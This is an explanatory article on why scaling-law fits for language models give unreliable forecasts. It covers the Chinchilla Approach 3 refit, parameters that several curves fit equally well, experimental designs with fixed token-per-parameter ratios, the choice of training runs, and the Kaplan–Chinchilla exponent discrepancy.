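At the Chinchilla model's scale, the published Approach 3 surface implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods both gave about 20. The disagreement could have meant that the formula was wrong.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper. They read each run's model size and compute from its point's position, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. They set aside five with unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter, and refitted the surface to the other 240.

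| Parameter | Published fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The new surface fitted 90% of the runs better than the one printed in the paper. Restoring digits lost to rounding closed 87% of the gap between the two in log likelihood, a statistical measure of fit. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a run with 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term B/D^β about 13% too large, which adds 0.04 to the predicted loss. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the rounded exponents also raise the recommended number of tokens by about 25%.

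The rest of the gap arose because the search stopped too early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it divides every change in the total penalty by the number of runs. The penalties were already tiny, since a 1% residual contributes only about 0.00001 when δ is 0.001. The optimiser's progress therefore fell below its stopping threshold before it reached the minimum.

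The same mistake produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The team used the bootstrap, which refits the surface to many random resamples of the runs and measures how much the estimates vary. Because the optimiser barely moved from its starting values, each refit gave almost the same estimates. The reported interval for a was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

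Their corrected surface gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two approaches. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimum is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the actual model's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. The formula therefore did not cause the disagreement. However, the corrected fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP.

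Some of the parameters are also much less certain than the recommendation. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530 and β from 0.366 to 0.452, while a hardly changed, at 0.512. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the Chinchilla results against other disturbances and also found the advice on dividing compute robust. Errors in the fit matter more for studies that used the individual parameters. In a summary for the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list several that relied on the faulty values, including work on the cost of running models after training and some of Epoch's own forecasts.

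### What a recovery test would have caught

A noise-free recovery test with the model sizes and token counts of the team's real runs would probably have exposed the early stopping before publication, and it would have required no further training.

A coverage test would have shown that the intervals were too narrow. With about 400 noisy runs, no sound method could estimate *a* to within 0.001, so intervals that narrow would have missed the true value in most simulations. Repeating the test with several true surfaces would be important, because an optimiser that hardly moves can look accurate if the true values lie near where it stops.

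Neither test would have detected the rounding, which happened after the fit. The simplest way to check for rounding is to recalculate the residuals from the values printed in the paper.

Other researchers can run such tests only if a paper fully describes its fitting procedure, and many papers do not. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not describe how they optimised the fit, and only 19 came with analysis code. Li's team could not determine the optimiser, objective or starting points that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020. When Li's team tried to fit that study's formula, the result consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point.

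In their experiments on real runs, the fitted law depended on the starting points. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that began at the published Chinchilla values ended almost exactly where it started, although the full grid of starting points found a better fit. On runs from their own models, the full grid gave the result furthest from the Chinchilla law. They could not tell from real data which result was closest to the truth, but a simulation would have shown this.

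### Additive or proportional errors

Variable projection and standard Approach 3 also make different assumptions about noise. Variable projection minimises squared errors in the loss itself, which is the best choice if every run has additive noise of the same size. Standard Approach 3 uses log residuals, which suit noise whose typical size is a fixed percentage of the loss. A given error in nats produces a larger log residual when the loss is low. If the penalty is squared, a run with a loss of 2 counts about four times as much as a run with a loss of 4, so a fit to log residuals gives more weight to the larger models.

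Czech and colleagues defend the additive assumption with data from six real experiments. In most of them, they found no strong evidence that the scatter changed with the compute budget. But additive and proportional noise would produce similar scatter over the range of most studies. If noise were proportional, a standard deviation of 0.03 at a loss of 3 would fall only to 0.02 at a loss of 2, which is easy to miss with a few runs per budget.

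Mlodozeniec and Frei prefer log residuals. They report "anecdotally" that these gave lower extrapolation errors than either squared errors or the Huber loss on untransformed losses, but they give no figures. They point out that variable projection does not directly apply to the standard objective, because the logarithm of E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) is not linear in E, A and B, so linear regression cannot solve for them. They think the faster and more reliable search may come with a worse objective, and they regard the choice of objective as an open question.

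Fitting log residuals could give better extrapolations even if the noise is additive. If the formula is slightly wrong, no single surface fits both small and large models, and a fit that favours the larger ones may forecast better at still larger scales. Czech and colleagues cannot test this with their simulations, because they generated every loss from the same formula they fitted and used only additive noise. These conditions favour variable projection and plain least squares.

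The limited evidence from real runs suggests that the choice of objective has a modest effect. On 217 of the Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues estimated a as 0.567 with squared errors in the loss and 0.557 with squared errors in its logarithm. Li and colleagues compared four objectives on three datasets and found that this choice changed the results somewhat less than other fitting decisions did, although the recommended amounts of training data still varied widely.

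*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) directly compares fits using a Huber loss on log residuals with fits using squared errors in the loss, on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute of the fitted ones. On one held-out set, the average error was about 9% with the Huber loss and about 11% with squared errors. On a second set, both were about 10%. This slightly favours log residuals, but the two fits also used different optimisers, and the paper scored both with the log-based Huber loss that only one of them had minimised. Both fits matched their training runs to within about 1% on average, so the choice of objective explains only a small part of their error on the larger runs.

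## When several curves fit the same runs equally well

A good optimiser finds the curve with the smallest error on the observed runs. Other curves may fit almost as well and give very different forecasts, and noise then determines which one fits best. A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. The second explanation for failed extrapolations is that the curve's parameters are not identifiable from the runs in many scaling studies, so even a flawless fitting method would give an unreliable forecast.

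### How a higher floor offsets a steeper exponent

Suppose a laboratory's runs range from x = 1 to x = 10,000 and the true curve is again L = 1.7 + 1.5x^(-0.15). The table compares this curve with two others of the same form. One has a lower floor, a shallower exponent and a coefficient A of 1.59, and the other has a higher floor, a steeper exponent and an A of 1.415.

| Compute (x) | E = 1.6, α = 0.133 | E = 1.7, α = 0.15 (true) | E = 1.8, α = 0.172 |
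|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.190 | 3.200 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 2.771 | 2.762 | 2.752 |
| 100 | 2.462 | 2.452 | 2.441 |
| 1,000 | 2.234 | 2.232 | 2.231 |
| 10,000 | 2.067 | 2.077 | 2.090 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.786 | 1.834 | 1.888 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 1.85 | 1.1 million | 4.6 million | 276 million |

Neither alternative differs from the true curve by more than 0.015 at the five scales up to x = 10,000. That difference is near the bottom of the range of noise typical of real experiments, 0.01 to 0.05. At a thousand times the largest run, the curves with the highest and lowest floors differ by 0.10. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take 250 times as much compute under the curve with the highest floor as under the one with the lowest. No amount of compute would reach a loss of 1.75 under the curve with the highest floor.

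The trade-off comes from the slope of the curve. For a small proportional increase in compute, the loss falls at a rate of α(L − E). A curve with a higher floor has less loss above the floor, so it needs a larger exponent to fall at the observed rate. At x = 100, the three curves' rates are 0.115, 0.113 and 0.110. The curves differ more clearly in how quickly the slope shrinks as compute grows, which depends on α alone. But measuring a change in slope requires either very precise loss measurements or a wide range of scales.

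More runs help tell the curves apart, but slowly. If each loss has noise of 0.03, a laboratory would need about 20 runs, spread evenly over the five smaller scales, to separate the outer two curves by three standard errors, and about 65 to separate the true curve from the one with the higher floor. A single run at x = 10,000,000 would separate the outer two just as well, but it would take a thousand times as much compute as the largest of the other runs.

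### Close fits with different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei describe this problem as a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many models that explain the same data about equally well. Their main example is ten simulated runs with budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and 2% noise. The true curve is a power law with no floor, whose exponent changes from 0.474 to 0.331 at about 1.7×10^18 FLOP. They fitted the usual formula, E + A·C^(−α), where E is the floor, starting one search near the parameters of each piece of the true curve.

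The two searches ended at different curves whose fitting losses (the average penalty that the search minimises) differed by less than 0.12%. The published fitting loss corresponds to an average residual of about 6%, and 0.12% of that residual is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet at 3×10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest simulated budget, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

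Mlodozeniec and Frei also proved that, at 3×10^23 FLOP, every curve within 1% of the best fitting loss predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239. The true curve gives 0.045, well below this band. The fitted formula can bend only by approaching a floor, so the fit represents the change of exponent as a levelling off of the loss. Noise of 2% would produce an average residual of only about 1.6%, so a laboratory that had measured its noise with repeated runs could have noticed that the residuals were too large. The example therefore combines two problems, an ambiguous fit and a wrong formula. Because Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the true curve to make several fits nearly optimal, the factor of 74.6 is not an estimate of what usually happens.

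Their evidence from real runs is more representative. They used 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple researchers' models and 81 from Delphi, an open suite of models built to test scaling laws. For each set, they searched for the surfaces that gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest budget while fitting the runs at least as well as the standard Approach 3 fit. As reported earlier, these surfaces differ by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss.

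Part of this range comes from the imperfect searches described in the previous section, which left some standard fits far above the minimum fitting loss. The worse a standard fit is, the more surfaces can match or beat it. The bands generally narrowed when Mlodozeniec and Frei used more starting points, although for Llama 3 a search from only 32 starting points found a better fit than the standard search from 3,125. A wide band does not mean the chosen forecast is wrong, and the Delphi developers' forecast held up at about 300 times their fitted budgets.

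### Proving how good a fit can be

A local search can find a good fit but cannot guarantee that no better one exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei get this guarantee from branch and bound, an established technique that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

They first rewrite the formula for a single resource x as L = E + G·r^s, where s is the natural logarithm of x divided by its smallest observed value. G is the loss above the floor E at that smallest value, and r = e^(−α) is the factor by which this excess shrinks whenever x grows by a factor of e. Because s is never negative for an observed run, raising E, G or r never lowers the run's predicted loss. If each unknown may vary only between two limits, setting all three to their lower limits gives the lowest prediction for every run, and setting all three to their upper limits gives the highest.

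The search then works with "boxes", each of which is a range of values for every unknown:

1. Start with one box that contains all the parameter values under consideration.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest loss that any curve in the box can predict for each run.
3. If the observed loss lies between them, count no error for that run. Otherwise, count the distance to the nearer limit, since every curve in the box must miss by at least that much.
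4. Average the penalties for these unavoidable errors. No curve in the box can have a lower fitting loss than this average.
5. Calculate the actual fitting loss at the box's lower and upper corners, and remember the best curve found so far.
6. Take the box with the lowest bound, cut it in half along its widest side, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for each half.
7. Discard any half whose bound is worse than the best curve found so far.
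8. Stop when the best curve is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

For example, suppose the observed loss at x = 10,000 is 2.08 and a box contains only curves with floors of at least 2.2. Every curve in the box misses this run by at least 5.6%. If the penalty for that miss already exceeds the penalty of a known curve, the search can discard the box without trying any other values inside it.

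A second version of the search finds the range of forecasts. To find the highest forecast, it examines boxes in order of the highest loss they can predict at the target scale, discarding those that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when every fit in the next box meets a slightly looser standard. A similar search, ordered by the lowest loss each box can predict, finds the lowest forecast. For the simulated example, the 98 searches needed to draw the band took at most 45 seconds each.

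The computation needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of boxes by eight for a three-parameter curve and by 32 for the five-parameter loss surface. Mlodozeniec and Frei could still establish the minimum fitting loss for all four sets of real runs, but guaranteed bands for the five-parameter surfaces exceeded their computing budget, so they used a local search from 20 starting points instead. This search may have missed more extreme surfaces, so the factors of 14 to 146 are lower limits on the range of surfaces that fit as well as the standard one.

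### Why a near-optimal band is not a confidence interval

The optimisation guarantee covers only which forecasts are possible among curves that fit one set of losses to a chosen standard, so the actual outcome may fall outside those forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei treat the losses as fixed, which they list as a limitation because training the same models with different random seeds would change both the best curve and the curves close to it. They also do not assign a probability to the 1% threshold.

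A confidence interval would need a threshold that depends on the noise and the number of runs. For ordinary least squares with ten runs and three unknowns, an approximate 95% interval for a forecast includes the forecasts of all curves whose sum of squared errors is at most about 80% above the minimum. The 1% band in the simulated example is therefore probably much narrower than a confidence interval. With 133 runs and five unknowns, the least-squares threshold falls to about 3%. Some of the standard fits to real runs ended far more than 3% above the minimum, so their bands may include surfaces that a statistical test would reject. These comparisons are rough because the standard objective uses the Huber loss on log residuals instead of squared errors.

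A recovery test with many sets of noise could measure the coverage of such bands, or how often they contain the true value. Mlodozeniec and Frei's other simulated example uses the correct formula, with a floor of 0.5, an exponent of 0.21 and noise of 0.1%. The near-optimal values form a long, curved region in which the floor and the exponent compensate for each other. They deliberately set a loose threshold, about 90 times the minimum fitting loss, to make this region visible. The example shows the shape of the ambiguity, but it doesn't measure coverage because it uses only a single set of ten runs.

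### Runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

The choice of runs can make the ambiguity worse. Many laboratories train every model in a series on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because the Chinchilla results suggest that this ratio uses compute well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proves that such a series provides poor evidence about the separate effects of model size and data.

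If D = kN for every run, the loss surface becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend only on N. If α and β are equal, the terms merge into one, (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and the runs can determine only the sum A + B/k^α. For example, the symmetric surface from the first section has A = B = 400 and both exponents equal to 0.31. A surface with the same exponents but A = 200 and B = 906 predicts practically the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. However, the best ratio is one token per parameter on the first surface and about 130 on the second.

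Published exponents usually differ a little, which separates the two terms in principle. The proof measures the separation with the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each run and a column for each unknown. Each entry is the change in one run's predicted loss for a small change in one unknown. The argument has four steps:

1. The column for A contains the values N^(−α), and the column for B contains D^(−β).
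2. When D = kN, each entry in the B column equals the matching entry in the A column multiplied by k^(−β)·N^(α−β).
3. If α and β are close, N^(α−β) is nearly the same for every run, so the two columns are nearly proportional. An increase in A can then cancel a decrease in B in every observed run.
4. The squared part of the B column that the A column cannot reproduce shrinks with the square of the gap between the exponents. The condition number of this pair therefore grows as 1/(α−β)².

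With the published Chinchilla exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), N^(α−β) changes by only 18% over a 15-fold range of model sizes. Halving the gap between the exponents would roughly quadruple the condition number and double the uncertainty in the poorly determined combination of A and B.

The proof applies only as the gap approaches zero. At the Chinchilla gap of 0.06, it does not guarantee that the confidence interval widens. The evidence for serious harm at realistic gaps comes from calculations with known parameters, which serve as simulations here. For 14 model sizes at a single ratio, the condition number of the A and B pair was between 1,000 and 10,000. With all five unknowns free, the calculated interval for A was about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient. These calculations use a linear approximation instead of repeated noisy fits, so they do not give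 the error of an actual forecast.

The formal result also requires every run to contribute to the curvature of the objective. The Chinchilla version of the Huber loss doesn't meet this requirement because it is linear for residuals above 0.001. But fitting still can't distinguish two surfaces that predict the same loss for every run, since any objective gives them the same penalty.

A developer can still use runs with a fixed ratio to forecast the loss of a larger model at the same 20 tokens per parameter, by fitting the simpler curve E + ψ/N^α, where ψ is the combined coefficient. The runs can in principle determine all three parameters, though the trade-off between the floor E and the exponent α remains. The fixed ratio becomes a problem when the developer uses the fit to recommend a different ratio or to state how much of the loss comes from limited data.

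### Varying the ratio

The remedy is to train at more than one ratio, and the paper gives a rule for choosing ratios before training begins. Calculate k^(−β) for each ratio k, using a published value of β. The variance of these values should be at least

(1 + m)²/κ

where m is the average of k^(−2β) and κ is the largest acceptable condition number, which the paper sets to 100. With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give k^(−β) values of 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance is 0.0151, above the threshold of 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 have a variance of only 0.0061, against a threshold of 0.0128, so they fail.

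The rule is only a first check, because it assumes that the exponents are almost equal. For runs at ratios of 20 and 100 on the paper's ten model sizes, the exact condition number is 80, which is acceptable. The paper recommends placing half the runs at each of two well-separated ratios, spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculating the exact condition number before training. Runs at ratios in between help less than runs at the ends, because they reduce the variance.

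Of the 24 published designs the paper could check, 11 met the threshold. The Chinchilla runs passed by a factor of more than five because grouping runs by compute varies the ratio within each group. A series with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 failed. Most of the failures missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which the paper says leaves the split between model size and data weakly determined but doesn't make the fit unusable.

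The tests on real models compared two ways of choosing runs. One kept the ratio between dataset size and model size at 12 fixed values from 1 to 5. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more. The researchers fitted four formulas to runs on five collections of text, using models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. On held-out runs just beyond the fitted ones, the varied grid gave the better forecast in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its average error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed ratios. The fixed-ratio formulas had matched the runs they were fitted to more closely, so a good fit was again misleading about forecast accuracy.

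The 1,500 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same trained models and vary only the random choices in the fitting. They cover only 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, and the varied grid had the lower average error in 49 of them. Its advantage was smaller when the two designs had the same number of runs. With equal numbers of runs, it had the lower error in 68.5% of the Chinchilla formula's comparisons among designs below the threshold.

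Larger public collections of runs give much weaker support. In five releases with 984 fully trained models, designs with varied ratios won only 47% of comparisons at the recommended threshold, and in all ten releases they won 50%. These tests compared one imperfect design with another, because no fixed-ratio subset met the threshold. When only the varied design met the chosen threshold, which was usually much looser, it won 53% to 76% of comparisons.

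Fits that forecast better also did not always have sensible fitted parameters. On Wikipedia text, one fit to the fixed-ratio runs implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the corresponding fit to the varied grid gave C^0.68. The second fit put the irreducible loss at zero, which is implausible for text. Mathematics and small experiments strongly support varying the ratio, but nobody has yet tested it directly on models with more than a billion parameters.

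### Different samples, different floors

Scaling studies can differ because of their hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) as well as noise in the losses. Small models are sensitive to these settings, so laboratories that try different random sets of them will find different best losses at each scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the fitted curve. They estimated a scaling law several times independently, each time from 128 runs on models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters.

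The estimated curves agreed well near the data, but their irreducible losses varied greatly. The numerical example above showed the same pattern with chosen curves instead of real runs. Far beyond the data, a forecast depends mostly on the estimated irreducible loss, and the models in this experiment were too small for their losses to come close to it. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the irreducible loss are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

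The number of hyperparameter settings tried matters because the law describes the best achievable loss at each scale. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings per scale, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate on models up to eight times larger than those in the fit. Their analysis suggests that the error in the best loss shrinks with the number of settings M as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Quadrupling the number of settings therefore halves the error if γ is 4 and divides it by 16 if γ is 1. They found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so the smallest models require trying the most settings.

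Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Post-norm models rescale the signal after each processing step, and pre-norm models rescale it before. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm models did better over the sizes tested. When each design was fitted with its own floor, the laws implied that post-norm models would overtake pre-norm models at larger scales. When the two designs shared a floor, the laws implied that pre-norm models would stay ahead.

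The larger models could not settle the question, because both versions of the fit predicted them about equally well. One can reasonably argue for a shared floor, since the unpredictability of the text does not depend on the architecture, but then the forecast comes partly from an assumption instead of the runs. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm, mainly because it did better near the data, where the fitted laws are most reliable, and because post-norm models were harder to tune.

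### Choosing runs that narrow the forecast

If several curves fit the runs equally well, a laboratory can best distinguish them with a new run where they predict different losses. In the numerical example, a run at x = 1,000 would barely help, because all three curves predict a loss of about 2.23 there. A run at x = 1 or x = 10,000 would help more.

The ends of the range matter for a straight line too. Suppose a laboratory fits a line on logarithmic axes to four model sizes, each ten times the last, and extends it to a size 1,000 times the largest. A 1% error at the largest observed size changes the forecast by about 1.6%, but the same error at the second-smallest size changes it by only about 0.2%. Lourie and colleagues use this kind of calculation to propose how to divide compute between scales. Their plan uses many runs of the smallest models and allows larger errors near the middle of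 the range. They have not yet tried it in an experiment.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automate the choice of runs. Their method starts with a list of possible runs, the cost of each, and the larger scales at which the laboratory wants a forecast. After training a few of the cheapest runs, it repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the law from 64 starting points and keep the distinct solutions that fit well.
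2. Estimate the uncertainty around each solution and give each one a weight according to how plausible it is.
3. Calculate the uncertainty of the forecast, which is the spread within each solution plus the disagreement between solutions.
4. Estimate how much each remaining run would reduce that uncertainty.
5. Divide this reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, and train the run with the highest score.

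Dividing by cost favours cheap runs without excluding expensive ones. A run that costs 100 times as much as another must reduce the uncertainty about 6.3 times as much to get the same score. Choosing a run took 1.3 seconds on average in one of the most demanding tasks, which is negligible next to the time needed to train a model.

Li and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with 65 scaling laws, using runs that other researchers had already trained. The method received a run's result only after selecting that run. The table gives R² on the held-out larger runs, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting their average loss. Each method could spend 10% of the total training cost, or 50% in the two tasks with an asterisk, where the runs differ less in cost. The "single fit" method also chooses runs to reduce forecast uncertainty, but it uses only the best-fitting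 solution.

| Task | Random choice | Single fit | Several fits | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mixture of training data* | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary size | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Parallel computation | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Limited training data | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
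| Sparse models* | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Model size and tokens | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The average score was 0.34 for random choice, 0.77 for the single-fit method and 0.79 for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing runs to improve the forecast, and keeping several solutions adds little on average. Li and colleagues also removed one source of uncertainty at a time and found that the spread within solutions mattered more than the disagreement between them. This suggests that gradual trade-offs, like the one between floor and exponent, are a bigger problem than separate solutions. Separate solutions can still matter in individual cases. For one law relating loss to learning rate and batch size, the full method scored 0.71 with 5% of the budget, while the single-fit method scored 0.57.

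The savings depend on what the laboratory wants to know. With 1% of the budget, the method found settings close to the best learning rate and batch size for a model with one billion parameters. But its average score for predicting losses in that task was −0.66, worse than always guessing the average loss. The savings were also calculated in retrospect, after all the runs had already been done.

Fitting all the runs gave an average score of 0.71, lower than the methods that used a fraction of them. If the formula were correct, extra data should usually improve a forecast. Li and colleagues attribute the result to formulas that do not quite match the real trend, so that small-scale runs can pull the curve away from the larger ones. Simply discarding the half of each collection that used less compute lowered the score to 0.61, and fitting only that half lowered it to 0.32.

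Laboratories can also get more information from each run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) analysed nearly 500 language models and found that including losses from earlier in training improved predictions. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) argues against training every candidate model to completion, because many runs add little information.

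Every method that chooses runs by their expected value calculates that value from the fitted formula. Li and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable if the trend changes abruptly beyond the low-compute runs in a way the formula cannot represent. The method could then choose runs that make the forecast precise but wrong.

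## When the true trend has a different form from the fitted one

The third reason extrapolations fail is misspecification, meaning that the true trend does not follow the fitted formula. A better optimiser or more runs at the same scales cannot correct the forecast in this case. Misspecification explains at least part of the best-known disagreement about scaling laws, between Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and the Chinchilla paper in 2022.

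### Two ways of counting parameters

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while the Chinchilla paper put the exponent at about 0.50. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the Kaplan law gives a best model size of about 820 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion.

The two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, and the Chinchilla team included them. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used a simulation to find out whether this difference could produce the higher exponent. Let N be the total number of parameters, M the number without embeddings, and C′ = 6MD the compute calculated from M. Their argument has five steps:

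1. Relate the two counts. The embeddings grow in proportion to the model's width, and the other parameters grow roughly as the cube of the width if depth and width increase together. Hence N = M + ωM^(1/3). The dimensions of the Chinchilla models give ω = 47,491.
2. Rewrite the Chinchilla loss surface in terms of M and C′: L = E + A/(M + ωM^(1/3))^α + B/(C′/(6M))^β.
3. Find the M with the lowest loss for a fixed C′. The best M satisfies C′ = 6M·[(βB/αA)·(M + ωM^(1/3))^(1+α)/(M + (ω/3)M^(1/3))]^(1/β), which is not a power law.
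4. Calculate the local exponent g, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. With t = M^(2/3)/ω, it is given by 1/g = 1 + (1/β)·[(1+α)(t + 1/3)/(t + 1) − (t + 1/9)/(t + 1/3)].
5. Simulate training curves for 20 models with M between 790 and 1.58 billion, which is close to the range Kaplan and colleagues used. Select the models with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fit a power law through them.

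With the corrected Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula in step 4 gives an exponent of 0.76 for the smallest models. The exponent rises to 0.98 near two million non-embedding parameters, then falls to 0.53 at 1.58 billion and approaches 0.51 beyond that. A straight line fitted to the resulting curve had a slope of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the constants originally published for Chinchilla. When N includes the embeddings, the two sets of constants give 0.51 and 0.46, respectively.

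The distortion is large because embeddings make up most of the parameters in small models. Their share is about 83% in a model with one million other parameters, half with ten million, and less than 5% with a billion. Across the simulated models, the Kaplan count therefore grows by a factor of two million, but the total parameter count grows by a factor of only about 3,700. Because the simulated losses contained no noise, more runs over the same range would have given the same wrong exponent, but runs with larger models would have shown the bend.

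Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they left them out.

A related simulation shows how excluding embeddings from compute can hide the lack of a floor in the fitted formula. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.057), using a formula without a floor. Pearce and Song fitted that formula to losses simulated from a surface with a floor of 1.82 and got an exponent of −0.069. When compute excluded the embeddings, the floorless curve matched the simulated losses well over the Kaplan range, so a researcher checking the fit would have had little reason to add a floor. The curve matched less well when compute included the embeddings.

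Other scaling studies still differ in what they count. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

### The competing account from real runs

A simulation can show that a cause can produce an error, but not that it was the only cause. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than 900 real training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. It starts from a close imitation of the Kaplan setup and corrects one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on two collections of web text.

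| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Counting accounts for 38% to 48% of the total drop. The final layer turns the model's output into a score for each token in the vocabulary, so it is a large part of a small model, as the embeddings are.

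Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually increases. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small budgets would ideally have finished training before warmup ended, but they needed extra tokens to get past it. This inflated the best token count at small budgets, so the best token count appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it really does, and the best model size more quickly.

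Both 2024 studies found that learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training, has little effect on the exponent, though the Chinchilla team had suspected otherwise.

Pearce and Song's account differs from that of Porian and colleagues partly because the two studies start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens processed between updates to the model. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, whereas Porian and colleagues start near the original one. But when Porian and colleagues reproduced the corrected figure, they needed both the old count and the long warmup to get 0.717. The simulation had reached 0.74 to 0.78 without any warmup effect, so its close match with 0.73 is probably partly luck. Pearce and Song describe the two studies as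 complementary and acknowledge that they sought to explain only the main cause.

Porian and colleagues point out that all three problems shrink with scale. The final layer becomes negligible, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and large models are less sensitive to the optimiser's settings. The small runs therefore followed a temporary trend, which the fitted power law continued to all larger scales.

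### Trends that change slope

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such changes. With one change of slope, or break, it is

L(x) = E + A·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Far below the scale d, the last factor is almost 1 and the loss above the floor falls as x^(−c₀). Far above d, the factor is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), so the loss above the floor falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). A smaller f makes the change between them sharper. Each further break adds a factor with three unknowns. The formula can also describe scores that get worse before they improve, which an ordinary power law cannot.

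Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four simpler formulas on a public set of scaling results, fitting each formula to results from smaller datasets and forecasting the results for larger ones. Their formula gave the best forecast on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. On one ImageNet task, its typical error was 0.7%, compared with 13% for a power law with a floor. The gains were much smaller for the loss of language models, where the power law with a floor already had errors below 0.2%. On several tasks, the extra flexibility made the forecasts worse. With one type of network on the Caltech101 images, the typical error was about 19% for the broken power law and 8% for a plain power law.

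The formula can forecast a break only if the runs contain signs of it. For c₁ = 0.5, the table shows how much the break lowers the loss above the floor, compared with a power law that continues unchanged.

| Scale | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| d/100 | 0.000000001% | 0.5% |
| d/10 | 0.0001% | 4.7% |
| d/2 | 0.3% | 18% |
| d | 6.7% | 29% |
| 10d | 68% | 70% |

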